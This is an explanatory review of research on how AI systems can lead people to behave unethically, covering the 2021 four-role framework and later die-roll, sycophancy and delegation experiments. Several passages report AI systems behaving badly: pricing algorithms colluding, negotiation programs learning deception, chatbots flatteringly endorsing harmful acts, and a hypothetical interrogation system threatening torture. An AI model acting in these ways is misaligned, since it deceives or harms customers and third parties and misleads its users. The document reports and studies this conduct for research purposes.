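# "Bad machines corrupt good morals": how AI agents can lead people to behave unethically

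## What did the 2021 paper claim, and on what evidence?

In *Bad machines corrupt good morals*, Köbis, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) set out a framework for studying how artificial intelligence (AI) can lead the people who use it to do harm, as distinct from harm AI does directly, as when hiring software reproduces racial bias. They argued that an AI system can draw a person into unethical behaviour in four ways: by setting a bad example, giving bad advice, joining in, or acting unethically on the person's behalf. The last worried them most, because people who hand wrongdoing to a machine can profit from it and still feel that they are decent.

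Nils Köbis and Iyad Rahwan worked at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, and Jean-François Bonnefon at the Toulouse School of Economics. In their paper, they reviewed existing research, most of it about how humans corrupt each other, and asked how far its findings apply to machines. They use "AI agent" to mean software that carries out tasks autonomously, without implying that the software has moral or legal responsibility. Their default position is that humans, whether programmers, designers or users, always bear the ultimate responsibility.

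"Bad machines corrupt good morals" takes its definition of unethical behaviour from earlier work in behavioural ethics, the study of how people act when tempted to do wrong. An act is unethical if it harms others and is either illegal or morally unacceptable to the wider community. This includes a salesperson lying about a product, but not a shop undercutting its rival's prices, because law and custom both accept undercutting even though the rival loses money.

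The review relies heavily on the finding that people acting alone mostly break rules only as far as they can justify doing so. If that is right, anyone who supplies a justification can increase cheating without increasing the reward. This raises the question of whether a machine can supply one too.

### Measuring lies with a die

Much of the evidence on justification comes from the die-roll task. A participant rolls a die in private, reports the number and earns more for a higher one. Nobody else sees the roll, so researchers can't tell from a single report whether the participant lied.

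Lying is easier to detect in a group's reports than in one person's. A fair die averages 3.5, so if a large group reports an average of 4, some of its members almost certainly lied. (The average among 100 honest people typically differs from 3.5 by about 0.17, roughly a third of the gap between 3.5 and 4.) If every liar claimed a six, a share *p* of liars would raise the average to 3.5 + 2.5*p*, so an average of 4 would mean that one in five participants had lied.

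In practice, many liars claim less than the maximum. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2013) introduced the task in *Lies in disguise* and found that about 20% of inexperienced participants lied to the fullest extent possible, which researchers call full cheating, while 39% were fully honest. Many others overstated their roll without claiming the most profitable number, which is called partial cheating. Nobody gains by falsely reporting the lowest-paying number, and honest people roll it one time in six. Researchers can therefore roughly estimate the share of honest participants by multiplying the share who report that number by six.

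Partial cheating makes little sense for someone who cares only about money, since a bigger lie pays more and nobody can catch it either way. It makes more sense for someone who also wants to seem honest. *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) pooled data from 90 papers that used this kind of task, with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. On average, participants gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. The paper's new experiments pointed to two main motives, wanting to be honest and wanting to be seen as honest.

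The discomfort of falling short on either count deters people from lying. Reducing that discomfort should therefore lead to more lying, even when the pay and the risk of getting caught stay the same. All four roles in the 2021 paper reduce it in some way.

### Role model and advisor

Köbis and colleagues compare the corrupting force of AI in these roles with that of a human in the same role. Their figure marks AI's force green if it is weaker than the human's, yellow if it is equal and red if it is stronger.

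A role model corrupts by example. People deciding whether to break a rule look at what others do, from which they can learn whether others approve of the act (an injunctive norm) and how common it is (a descriptive norm). Experiments on humans show that beliefs about how common rule-breaking is have a particularly strong effect. The worry is that people take the same cue from machines. Human traders, for instance, might copy the manipulative strategies of trading algorithms. *How AI’s growing influence can make humans less moral* (2021), a newspaper version of the argument in the Los Angeles Times, gives the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that started posting racist and misogynistic messages within 16 hours on Twitter, which people who saw them could imitate.

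In 2021 the evidence that machines could corrupt people as role models was thin and, on balance, against the idea. Researchers had run robot versions of the classic peer-pressure experiments, with mixed and mostly negative results for adults, and none of these studies involved a moral choice. Children seemed easier to sway, and some work suggested that machines could change children's view of what counts as a moral transgression. Adults who resist machines might still copy one that passes for a human online. A trader, for example, might copy a rival without knowing it is an algorithm. Köbis and colleagues rated AI's corrupting influence as a role model below a human's. That seems a fair reading of the studies, but none of them showed adults a machine that profited from cheating.

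Advice is a more direct influence than example. People tend to follow advice and orders, especially from authority figures, and an advisor who stands to gain from dishonesty can talk someone into it, especially if that person also profits. AI advisors were already common when the paper came out. Amazon's chief scientist described Alexa as growing from an assistant into an advisor, and the company Gong sold software that analyses recorded sales calls and coaches salespeople. An AI advisor whose only objective is profit may recommend deceiving customers if that turns out to be profitable. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Behavioral AI Safety & Ethics* cites a 2017 result from Facebook researchers, whose negotiating programs learned without instruction that deception works.

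When asked, people often express reluctance to rely on algorithms. The yellow rating for the advisor depends on a single experiment that measured what people did instead. In *The corruptive force of AI-generated advice*, Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2021) found that dishonest advice from the language model GPT-2 raised lying in a die-roll task as much as dishonest advice from humans did. The main analysis detected no difference between the two sources, which is a weaker result than showing that they are equal. The paper was a preprint with Köbis as one of its two lead authors, and it covered one model and one task. However, the experiment was large and preregistered and used real AI output, so it was stronger evidence than existed for the other three roles in 2021. Köbis and colleagues concluded only that corrupting advice from machines deserves to be taken as seriously as corrupting advice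 from people.

### Partner and delegate

Partners in crime work together towards a result that benefits them both, see that they can reach it dishonestly, and do so. People cheat more in this situation than when they face temptation alone. One reason is conformity. Another is that helping a partner feels good, which can make people overlook whoever is harmed. Each partner can also blame the other, and this is easiest for the one who did not start it, which is why accepting a bribe is easier than asking for one.

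The paper's example of a machine partner is a text generator that a student teams up with to produce a fake essay. It is unclear how much of the psychology of human partnerships applies to machine partners. The studies that Köbis and colleagues cite suggest that people do assign machines some of the blame for bad outcomes, although humans working with fairly simple machines still saw themselves as mainly responsible. A person can excuse a lie by saying it helped a colleague, but it is not obvious that anyone thinks of a text generator as benefiting from anything. People also respond less emotionally to machines than to humans. This could make unethical behavior less likely, because it weakens the excuse of helping a partner, or more likely, because it may also weaken guilt. It was also unknown whether people would worry about a machine reporting them. Köbis and colleagues call much of this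 "speculation", and they do not say in discussing the partner role whether a machine accomplice is worse than a human one.

A person who hands a task to a delegate is called the principal. Principals generally seem to prefer having a delegate break a rule to breaking it themselves. Often they give no dishonest order, but name the result they want and avoid asking how the delegate will get it. If the harm comes to light, they can blame the delegate. Drugov, Hamman and Serra (2014), in *Intermediaries in corruption*, tested part of this with a laboratory game that simulated petty bribery between citizens and officials. Adding an intermediary reduced both sides' moral reluctance and increased corruption.

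People who delegate a task to a machine normally specify only the result they want. A seller on an online market can tell a pricing algorithm to maximise revenue, and such algorithms may learn to coordinate with one another to keep prices high, at customers' expense. Because the seller never asked for collusion, they have plausible deniability and can tell others, or themselves, that they didn't request the wrongdoing. The paper gives two more examples. The user of an interrogation system asks for a confession without realising that the system threatens torture to get one, and the user of a sales system wants more sales and overlooks the deceptive tactics that produce them.

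Köbis and colleagues group together several kinds of people who delegate tasks to AI. Some don't know that the algorithm does harm. Others could find out but prefer not to. Others want the harm and use AI to carry it out, for example by writing fake reviews or imitating a chief executive's voice in a fraudulent phone call. The first group's morals haven't changed, and the problem is bad software. The third group was already willing to do harm, though AI makes their fraud cheaper and harder to trace. The paper's title best fits the second group, who would not have cheated unaided but do so through a machine because they can avoid looking at what it does.

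### How strong was the case against the delegate?

The paper rates AI delegates as more corrupting than human ones. Köbis and colleagues reasoned from research on human delegation and some findings on how people feel when they delegate to AI. They had no experiment to cite showing that people cheat more through a machine than through a human.

For evidence about feelings, Köbis and colleagues relied on *ME, YOU OR AI?* (Leyer and Schneider, 2019), which studied how willing people are to delegate strategic business decisions and how they react to the outcomes. People reacted more intensely when the decision had gone to another person than when it had gone to an AI system. Köbis and colleagues inferred that letting an algorithm do the "dirty job" of breaking rules probably reduces guilt and remorse. That is a fairly long step, because the participants were judging how a business decision turned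 out, and people who react mildly to that may still feel just as guilty about a lie. The study also found that people were less likely to delegate to AI than to a person, which counts against the fear that they will rush to delegate to AI. Köbis and colleagues do acknowledge that people hesitate to hand tasks to static algorithms.

*Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) offers a somewhat closer comparison. It reports a laboratory experiment with both human and machine delegates, and the results suggest that decision-makers escape punishment more easily when they delegate to a machine. This supports the idea that a machine is good cover, but the experiment provides little evidence about whether people cheat more once they have that cover.

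In the working-paper version, Köbis and colleagues acknowledge that their assessment largely extrapolates from research on humans corrupting humans, because experiments comparing humans with AI in the four roles were lacking. The red rating is best read as a prediction. It was reasonable, since the mechanism was well documented in humans, and machines appeared to have more of the features that drive it.

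### Influencers and enablers

Because of those features, "Bad machines corrupt good morals" sorts the roles into two groups. Role models and advisors are influencers, which take no part in the act but can change what a person thinks is right. Partners and delegates are enablers, which take part in the act. They don't have to change anyone's mind, only make people comfortable acting on selfish wishes they already have.

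Köbis and colleagues name three properties that make AI a comfortable enabler of unethical behavior: opacity, anonymity and social distance. Few people can see how an algorithm reaches its results, so someone who delegates a task to it can avoid knowing that it cheats. Automated wrongdoing leaves little trace of whoever started it, which lowers that person's risk of exposure. The victims also remain abstract because the person never meets them. These properties make it easier for people to gain from wrongdoing while still believing that they live up to their own standards. Köbis and colleagues think AI enablers probably aid this self-deception more than human ones do, and they say the idea needs testing.

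They still took the influencers seriously, because a weak influence can add up across many users. More than 100 million people were using assistants such as Siri and Alexa at the time. If an assistant's advice led one user in a thousand to commit a single dishonest act, that would be 100,000 dishonest acts, and no human advisor has an audience of that size. The ratings describe a single encounter, so a role that rates low could do more total damage than one that rates high.

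### What the authors left open

Köbis and colleagues describe the four roles as archetypes that may overlap. For example, their paper treats deepfakes, realistic fake audio and video, as work for a delegate, while their Los Angeles Times article presents them as the main example of a partner. They also say the list may be incomplete, since talking to a chatbot may loosen people's inhibitions. *The corrupting influence of AI as a boss or Counterparty* proposes two additions. An AI boss can coerce its employees. People may be tempted to treat an AI counterparty, the other side in a deal, in ways they would not treat a human, and to excuse this by saying it is only a machine. People usually cannot opt out of dealing with either, whereas those who delegate to an AI choose to do so.

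The results of every experiment in this field also depend on how the AI was programmed. In early simulations, an algorithm that cooperated about as well as humans do in strategic games lied as much as possible in a collaborative cheating task. If an agent is built only to maximise payoffs, nothing would limit its lying. The advisor problem would disappear if developers could guarantee that AI never gave unethical advice, but specifying human values precisely enough to do so is notoriously difficult. "Bad machines corrupt good morals" therefore calls for researchers to agree on an open, standard protocol and to test differently calibrated algorithms, so that a finding about one program is not mistaken for a finding about AI in general.

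"Bad machines corrupt good morals" mainly called for experiments that tempt people with real money and compare a human with an AI in the same role, to learn which corrupts more and by how much. Surveys about hypothetical algorithms would not be enough, because people's stated reluctance can differ widely from their behaviour. The paper also called for research on whether telling people that they are dealing with an AI reduces its influence, and when people would rather not be told. A team that included Köbis later ran the missing delegation experiments, and the Max Planck Institute for Human Development announced the 2025 results in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*.

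## Can AI advice, example or partnership make people behave worse?

The best evidence concerns advice, which researchers have tested with real AI output and real money. In the GPT-2 experiment on which the advisor's 2021 rating was based, Leib and colleagues studied 1,572 people in a paired version of the die-roll task. The first player, who in most groups had read some advice, rolled a die in private and reported a number. The second player saw that report, rolled another die and reported a number too. The pair earned money only if the two numbers matched, and higher matches paid more. First players reported an average of 4.22 without advice, 4.22 after honest advice from GPT-2, and 4.99 after dishonest advice from GPT-2.

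A liar in that game could claim to be helping a partner. The follow-up, *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2023), removed this excuse by using the ordinary die-roll task, in which each person reports alone. It also used a much larger language model, GPT-J.

### The GPT-J experiment

The researchers recruited 367 people to write advice. Some could earn £3 if a reader reported the true roll, and the rest could earn £3 if a reader reported a six. Only four texts counted for payment, and their readers rolled on screen so that the researchers could see who lied. Each text had to be at least 50 words long, contain no numbers and not mention the writer's bonus. The researchers then trained GPT-J further on the honest texts and, separately, on the dishonest ones, so that it could generate new advice of either kind.

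Two coders who did not know the experimental design screened both human and AI texts for whether they made sense, followed the rules and clearly recommended one course of action. They passed 79% of the AI texts, 57% of the honest human texts and 65% of the dishonest human texts. After also dropping texts with poor grammar scores, the researchers drew 20 at random from each of the four kinds.

Another 1,817 people then did the die-roll task. The number they reported determined a payoff between £0.50 and £3, and one in ten received the money. The researchers randomly divided them into nine groups of about 200. One group got no advice. The other eight covered every combination of honest or dishonest advice, human or AI author, and disclosed or undisclosed source. Only the last row of the table comes from a group that knew the source.

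| Advice | Average report | Excess over 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.98 | 0.48 |
| Dishonest, from AI | 4.59 | 1.09 |
| Dishonest, from a human | 4.58 | 1.08 |
| Honest, from AI | 4.00 | 0.50 |
| Honest, from a human | 3.92 | 0.42 |
| Dishonest, from AI, source disclosed | 4.61 | 1.11 |

Dishonest AI advice raised the average reported die roll by 15%. Honest reports would average 3.5, so only the excess over 3.5 reflects lying, and that excess more than doubled, from 0.48 to 1.09. Press coverage misreported the 15% rise as people becoming "15 per cent more likely to lie".

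Many of the people who followed dishonest AI advice seem to have lied by less than it recommended, although the human advisors had earned their bonus only for sixes. Honest reports would be sixes 16.67% of the time, but sixes made up 20.65% of reports without advice and 32.44% after dishonest AI advice. If a share *p* of people cheat fully, claiming a six whatever they roll, and nobody else falsely claims one, sixes make up 1/6 + 5*p*/6 of all reports. On that assumption, roughly 5% of people cheated fully without advice and 19% did with it. Full cheating by 19% of people would raise the average by only about 0.47, so more than half of the excess of 1.09 probably came from partial cheating.

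Honest advice had no detectable effect, whether an AI or a human wrote it. This fits the view that people tempted to cheat already know that lying is wrong but lack excuses for it. Participants who knew the source also rated how justifiable it was to overstate a roll, on a scale from 0 to 100. Ratings averaged 41 after dishonest advice and 28 after honest advice, with no detectable difference between AI and human advice. Participants gave these ratings after reporting their rolls, so some may have been excusing what they had just done. On a scale where 100 meant the advisor was fully responsible, their ratings averaged 28 for AI advisors and 27 for human ones, so they did not put most of the blame on the advisor.

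Paying writers only for sixes may have made their advice unusually pushy, so Leib and colleagues ran four more groups. These groups received advice from writers who earned whatever their reader earned, or from GPT-J trained on such advice. Reports were again higher than without advice, although in one group the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

A more serious limit is that the experiment doesn't show how often an AI gives dishonest advice. GPT-J recommended lying because the researchers had trained it to. Leib and colleagues point out that an algorithm first has to produce corrupting advice and a person then has to follow it, and their experiment tested only the second step.

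### Chatbots that take the user's side

Research on sycophancy, AI systems' tendency to flatter and agree with users, gives some idea of how often chatbots approve of bad conduct. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 language models of the GPT-4o generation. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that the poster was in the wrong in every case, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of them. The team also gave the models statements describing harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a piece of work. Among the responses that clearly took a position, 47% endorsed the act.

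Endorsing a user's plan is milder than proposing one, but it may give the user the same excuse. Cheng and colleagues tested the effects of endorsement in three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two, people imagined being in a conflict and read a reply that supported or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives, over eight turns, with a chatbot that the researchers had set up to take their side or not. Participants then rated their willingness to apologise, put things right or change their own behaviour. Average ratings were 28% and 21% lower after supportive replies in the imagined conflicts, and 10% lower in the live chats, where the gap was about half a point on a seven-point scale. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared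 with 50% of those who had received support.

It is hard to say how much of this harm flattery caused. The researchers compared the flattering AI with one that disapproved of the user's behaviour, so support may have made people less willing to apologise, or criticism may have made them more willing. They had no neutral condition because they found that people often read "neutral" replies as approval. They also mainly measured intentions rather than actions, and failing to apologise after a quarrel would often fall outside the 2021 paper's definition of unethical behaviour. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) does compare a flattering AI with a neutral one, but its main result is about how people experience contact with others rather than how they treat them.

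A later experiment with money at stake found no detectable effect of advice on donations. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision in a live chat with ChatGPT-5.5, some did so with another participant, and the rest got no advice. The chatbot affirmed the user in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisors, and participants rated it more trustworthy and convincing. But donations averaged £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

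The chatbot may still have had an effect. Going by the reported test, talking to the AI rather than to nobody could plausibly have lowered the average donation by as much as about £10 or raised it by as much as about £1. Maier and colleagues also mention a 2026 study by Babin and Chauhan in which human advice made people more generous in economic games than AI advice did.

The content of the advice may explain why AI and human advisors had such similar effects. When the chatbot suggested an amount to donate, its suggestions averaged £36.70, close to the human advisors' £35.90 and more than people went on to give. (Asked to make the decision itself, with no user to talk to, the same model gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times.) Nobody had told ChatGPT to push users towards selfishness, whereas GPT-J's training had made it push them towards lying. An advisor that mostly goes along with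 people may leave their behaviour roughly unchanged. That is less alarming than the GPT-J result, but it offers little reassurance when the user already plans to do something wrong. The experiment can't show what happens in that case, because keeping lottery winnings isn't wrong in that sense.

### Does it help to disclose that the advisor is an AI?

Governments have favoured rules that make AI systems identify themselves, and the 2021 paper called for tests of whether this weakens their influence. In the GPT-J experiment it did not. Readers of dishonest AI advice reported 4.59 on average when they did not know the source and 4.61 when they did. The GPT-2 experiment had the same outcome. However, the "undisclosed" groups knew there was a 50% chance that an AI had written the advice, so both experiments compared people who knew the source was an AI with people who suspected it. Neither shows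 how people react to AI-written advice when they firmly believe that a human wrote it. That matters because readers could not tell AI-written advice from human-written advice. In the GPT-J experiment, 401 out of 803 guessed the source correctly, which is no better than chance.

Cheng and colleagues came closer to comparing AI advice with human advice. In one of their experiments, 801 people imagined being in a conflict and read a reply written by AI. The researchers attributed the same replies either to an AI or to another person. Participants trusted the reply less and rated its quality lower when they thought it came from an AI. The supposed source made no detectable difference to how much flattery affected their willingness to make amends.

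Stronger warnings have not done much better. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with a version of GPT-4o instructed to take their side. Participants saw no label, a banner saying that the chatbot was an AI, or a banner warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. Some of the warnings added that this could harm their relationships and well-being. The plain AI label had no detectable effect on any measured outcome. The warnings about flattery slightly reduced trust in the chatbot, but they did not reliably make people less sure that they were right or more willing to make amends. The results are consistent with a small benefit from the warnings, but not a large one.

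Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may work by making people feel understood, a feeling that none of the labels reduced. In the die-roll task, people may simply be using bad advice as an excuse, in which case they may not need to trust whoever gave it.

### Does AI advice soften punishment?

In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) tested whether other people accept advice as an excuse for selfishness. Participants chose between keeping 100 points for themselves and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a charity. Some had first read advice, from GPT-4 or from a person, to take the selfish or the generous option. A separate group of 633 Americans then judged these choices. They could spend up to 20 of their own points on punishment, and each point spent took away three from the person being judged.

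The judges spent an average of 5.41 points punishing selfish choices made without advice. They spent 4.34 points, about a fifth less, when the person had received selfish advice, and 6.12 when the person had ignored generous advice. They punished selfish people almost equally whether the selfish advice came from an AI (4.33 points) or a human (4.35), even though they held those who followed an AI more responsible.

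The discount was small, saving a selfish person about 3 points out of 100, or 13 pence. Part of it seems to be a reward for following advice of any kind, since judges were slightly harsher even on generous people who had ignored selfish advice from a human. But following advice made a bigger difference to the punishment of selfish choices. The judges knew which option the advice recommended but didn't read the advice itself. They might have been more lenient if they had read a persuasive text, or less lenient if the text was obviously self-serving. On this evidence, an AI advisor protects people from punishment about as much as a human one does. In Feier and colleagues' study of delegation, by contrast, machines seemed to give more protection than humans.

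### Learning from a machine's example

Köbis and colleagues expected a role model to corrupt people by changing their beliefs about how common and how acceptable an act is. The GPT-J experiment offers some indirect support for this. On scales from 0 to 100, participants who had read dishonest advice rated lying about the die as more common (76 against 67) and more appropriate (34 against 26) than those who had read honest advice did. AI texts seemed to shift these beliefs about as much as human texts did.

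However, the advice experiments did not directly test whether people copy machines, because participants read a recommendation rather than watching a machine cheat and profit from it. The experiments also did not include children, whom the 2021 review described as easier to sway than adults. In a November 2026 study by Sumer Vaid, AI agents readily copied cheating from one another, but this is poor evidence about whether people would copy them. Without a direct test, the low 2021 rating for role models remains tentative.

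### Partners, and machines that receive the lie

There is also little evidence on machine partners. A direct test would let a person and an AI earn money together from a lie, and compare the result with two people doing the same. In the GPT-2 experiment, pairs could cheat together, but both players were human and the AI only gave advice.

There is better evidence on whether people lie more to machines than to other people. In *Honesty in the Digital Age* (2018), Maréchal, Cohn and Gesche asked students in Zurich to flip a coin ten times, usually at home, and paid them 2 Swiss francs (about $2) for each winning flip they reported. Honest students would report wins about half the time. Those who reported to an experimenter by Skype voice call claimed about 54% wins, and those who filled in an online form claimed about 62%. This implies that callers misreported 7.6% of their losing flips and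 form users 23.4%, about three times the share.

Whether a person or a machine received the report mattered more than whether participants spoke or typed. Participants who typed their results to a live experimenter claimed 55.9% wins, close to the callers. Those who spoke to an automated system that played an experimenter's recorded voice claimed 60.1%, close to the form users. People reporting to a machine were also almost three times as likely to claim eight or more wins, a result that would make a human listener suspicious. Maréchal and colleagues concluded that people care less about looking honest when no person is there to hear them, which weakens the moral deterrent to lying.

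In a second experiment, the researchers let people choose between the call and the form. Those who had claimed more wins in an earlier round, and so were more likely to have cheated, chose the form more often. Part of the extra dishonesty that companies see when they automate a service could therefore come from dishonest customers choosing the machine, in addition to any effect the machine has on other customers.

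The machines in these experiments were a web form and a recorded voice from 2013 and 2014, not AI. They gained nothing from the lie, so they weren't accomplices, and they resemble an AI counterparty more than a partner. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (Protte and Mir Djawadi, 2025) describes a similar result from a 2024 experiment by Biener and Waeber, in which people reported random draws more honestly to a human than to a chatbot.

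In all these cases the liar could not be caught. Protte and Mir Djawadi added a risk of detection to the die-roll task. A human or a machine checked reports, and false ones carried a large fine. In 2021 it was still an open question whether people would worry about a machine exposing them. When participants knew how the checking worked, they cheated about as much with a machine auditor as with a human one. When the process was unclear, they overstated their rolls by more if the auditor was a machine. Partial cheating became less common, and people tended either to report honestly or to claim the maximum.

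A machine auditor can apparently deter people as well as a human auditor can, provided they understand how it will catch them. A machine with no power to punish may also have some effect. Protte and Mir Djawadi cite experiments in which people cheated less in front of a robot or digital avatar that seemed aware of what they were doing than when they were alone.

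## Do people cheat more when an AI acts for them?

In the main experiments on the subject, people cheated far more through a machine than in person, but how much more depended on how they gave the machine its orders. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports the kind of delegation experiment that the 2021 paper had called for. Nils Köbis led the work with Zoe Rahwan of the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, and both of his 2021 co-authors took part. The effect of delegation on people shows only in the orders they give, whether or not the machine obeys them.

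### Three ways to instruct a machine

The 597 Americans in study 1 did a ten-roll version of the die-roll task, earning one cent for a reported 1, two cents for a 2 and so on. A control group reported their own rolls. Three other groups left the reporting to a machine, each using a different delegation interface (the way a principal instructs the machine).

One group wrote if–then rules for which number the machine should report for each of the six rolls, so anyone who wanted to cheat had to state the false report explicitly. People in another group each chose one of three sets of example reports for the machine to learn from. The first set was accurate, the second somewhat inflated and the third all sixes. People in the last group each set a dial with seven notches, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". Each notch stood for a target total, and the program altered rolls at random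 until they added up to that total. The machines were simple programs rather than modern AI.

Everyone saw the same ten rolls, which added up to 35. Participants earned 35 cents if they reported honestly and 60 cents if they cheated fully, so they could gain at most 25 cents by lying.

| Who reported the rolls | Share of participants who were honest |
|---|---|
| The participant | About 95% |
| A machine following if–then rules | About 75% |
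| A machine trained on chosen examples | About 50% |
| A machine set with the dial | About 15% |

Köbis and colleagues had predicted more cheating with the examples and the dial, because both let a principal obtain a lie without describing it. They had not expected honesty to fall from 95% to 75% with if–then rules, which don't offer that deniability. People may have cheated more because a machine was reporting for them, or because they decided once for all ten rolls, whereas someone reporting in person has to tell each lie separately. No group wrote rules in advance for their own reports, so the experiment can't separate these explanations.

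Study 2 repeated the design with 801 people and made delegation optional. When offered if–then rules, 53% delegated, compared with 51% when offered the examples and 50% when offered the dial. The researchers had expected more people to delegate when the interface was vague. In *Tempted to cheat?*, a Max Planck Institute for Human Development interview about the research, Zoe Rahwan says the team had expected people to delegate willingly to profit without the full moral burden. If people delegated for that reason, the dial should have attracted more of them than the rules did.

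With each interface, the people who chose to delegate were about as honest as the participants in study 1. Study 1 assigned people to interfaces at random, so self-selection cannot explain its results. The results from people who chose to delegate would be weak evidence on their own, because those people may already have been more willing to cheat.

### Do people ask more of a machine than of a person?

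Neither study included a human agent, so neither could show whether people cheat more when they delegate to a machine than to a person. To make that comparison, 390 people in Study 3 wrote instructions in ordinary language, once for a human agent and once for a chatbot. They later stated which numbers they had wanted each agent to report, and the researchers used those answers to classify the instructions.

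About 25% of the requests were dishonest, a similar share to that with if–then rules, and there was no significant difference between requests to humans and requests to machines. Human raters who read the instructions judged more of them dishonest (40%), but also found no difference between the two kinds of agent. The researchers had predicted that people would request more dishonesty from machines. They could have missed a modest difference, particularly because each participant wrote instructions for both a human and a machine and may have wanted to be consistent.

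Study 4 found a small difference in a task closer to ordinary life. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then had to declare their income and pay a 35% "tax" that went to the Red Cross. Principals intended machine agents to declare 82.9% of the income and human agents to declare 85.0%, so the undeclared share was about a seventh larger with machines. The gap was statistically significant, and Köbis and colleagues point out that even two percentage points could matter a great deal to a tax authority. The result comes from 695 of the 993 people recruited. Most of the others had written instructions that made no sense in the task, such as asking the agent to change the tax rate.

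The interface had a larger effect than whether people delegated to a machine or a human. When people delegated to a machine and only the interface changed, the share of people who were honest fell from 75% to 15%. When the interface stayed the same, replacing the human with a machine changed requests by about two percentage points in one task and had no detectable effect in the other.

A human delegate might have the same effect as a machine if people could instruct both with a dial, but none of the studies tested this. Managers who give their staff a sales target already do something similar. Köbis and colleagues argue that machines allow a wider range of interfaces than humans do, including some that make cheating easier to request. That is a good practical reason to worry about machines, but it differs from the 2021 rating that an AI delegate corrupts people more than a human one does.

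Later papers interpret the findings differently. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) says they show that the form of delegation matters, while *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) draws the broader conclusion that delegation makes dishonesty more likely. The broader conclusion is right when delegating to an AI is compared with doing the task oneself, but there is much less evidence for it when the comparison is with asking another person.

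The clearest sign that people treat machines differently comes from a supplementary study in which principals gave no instructions. Instead, they looked at agents' past die-roll reports and picked one to act for them. They preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine, but were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. Choosing an agent by its record also makes it easier for principals to deny responsibility, since they never have to ask for anything. People often choose services this way in practice.

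### Was the dial a fair test?

Only one of the dial's seven notches counted as honest, so someone choosing at random would look honest 14% of the time, almost exactly the share observed. The honest share alone is not enough to tell people who wanted to cheat from those who didn't understand the dial or didn't care where they set it. This is less of a problem for the other interfaces. Someone choosing at random among the three sets of examples would look honest a third of the time, well below the actual 50%, and random if–then rules would almost never be honest.

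Köbis and colleagues relabelled the ends of the dial "not prioritize profit at all" and "fully prioritize profit", and the results held, so the original wording was not the only reason people avoided the honest end. The main findings also held when they analysed the numbers reported instead of sorting people into categories. But neither check rules out careless choices, because random settings would also inflate the reports. With the targets used in a later version of the dial, random settings would produce an average total of about 48 instead of 35.

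Köbis and colleagues found that the examples and the dial, taken together, raised the odds of full cheating relative to partial cheating. *Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation* (Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues, 2025), which shares two authors with the Nature paper, used the later version of the dial and tested 788 people. With the original labels, 31% of participants chose maximum profit, more than twice the 14% expected from random choice. Another 11% chose maximum accuracy, and 20% chose the middle notch. Some participants said they were trying to raise their bonus without straying too far from accuracy.

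Many people chose their dial setting deliberately, and many wanted the largest possible lie. But participants who saw the original labels earned an average bonus of 51 pence. Honesty paid 35 pence, random settings would have paid about 48, and full cheating paid 60. Under the paper's scoring rule, about 85% of people cheated with the dial, but that figure makes them sound greedier than they were.

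### Why did people cheat with the dial?

Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to plausible deniability. Zoe Rahwan compares it to the difference between telling someone exactly how to lie on a tax form and asking them to minimise the tax bill while ignoring how they do it. Engelmann and colleagues object that the three interfaces differ in too many ways for a comparison to establish any particular mechanism. So they gave everyone the dial and varied what people knew about it and how its ends were labelled.

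Half the participants could preview the reports that each setting of the seven-point dial would produce. They tried 7.5 settings on average, compared with 2.8 in the other group, and the preview helped them predict their payoffs. But they asked for about as much cheating as the other group. The average setting was 4.28 with the preview and 4.09 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

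Changing the labels had a much larger effect. When the ends were labeled "maximize honesty" and "maximize cheating", the average setting fell from 4.80 to 3.56. The share choosing the honest end rose from 11% to 30%, and the share choosing the opposite end fell from 31% to 20%.

This counts against the idea that people cheat through a dial because they can't tell what it will do. Engelmann and colleagues suggest that "maximize profit" may sound like a reasonable goal in a paid experiment. Some participants may even have taken the setting as permission, since the researchers had put it there. Participants rated a high setting as more morally permissible under the original labels than under the new ones. But misunderstanding can't fully explain the cheating, because one in five people chose a setting labelled "maximize cheating".

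The written instructions of study 3 also suggest that the chance to be vague is not enough. People could write as vaguely as they liked, and they had watched a video showing how an agent carried out honest and dishonest instructions. They still requested far less cheating than people did with the dial. (This compares separate studies with different participants, so it is suggestive only.)

Asking people about their feelings has not established whether delegation makes cheating feel less wrong. Köbis and colleagues asked participants about guilt and responsibility, but the answers had no clear interpretation. Engelmann and colleagues found little guilt under any version of the dial. Participants might feel little guilt because delegation makes cheating feel less wrong, or because they never thought they were doing anything wrong. The claim that delegation has this effect therefore rests on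 people's behavior rather than their reported feelings.

### Small stakes and visible rolls

The rolls appeared on a screen, so the researchers could tell who had lied. Köbis and colleagues acknowledge that this tends to make people more honest. In Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi's experiment, where the roll was private, only 39% of participants were fully honest, compared with 95% of the control group here. Visible rolls may discourage people from lying in person more than from having a machine lie for them. If so, private rolls would narrow the gap between reporting in person and delegating. The comparison among the three interfaces is more reliable, because everyone's rolls were equally visible.

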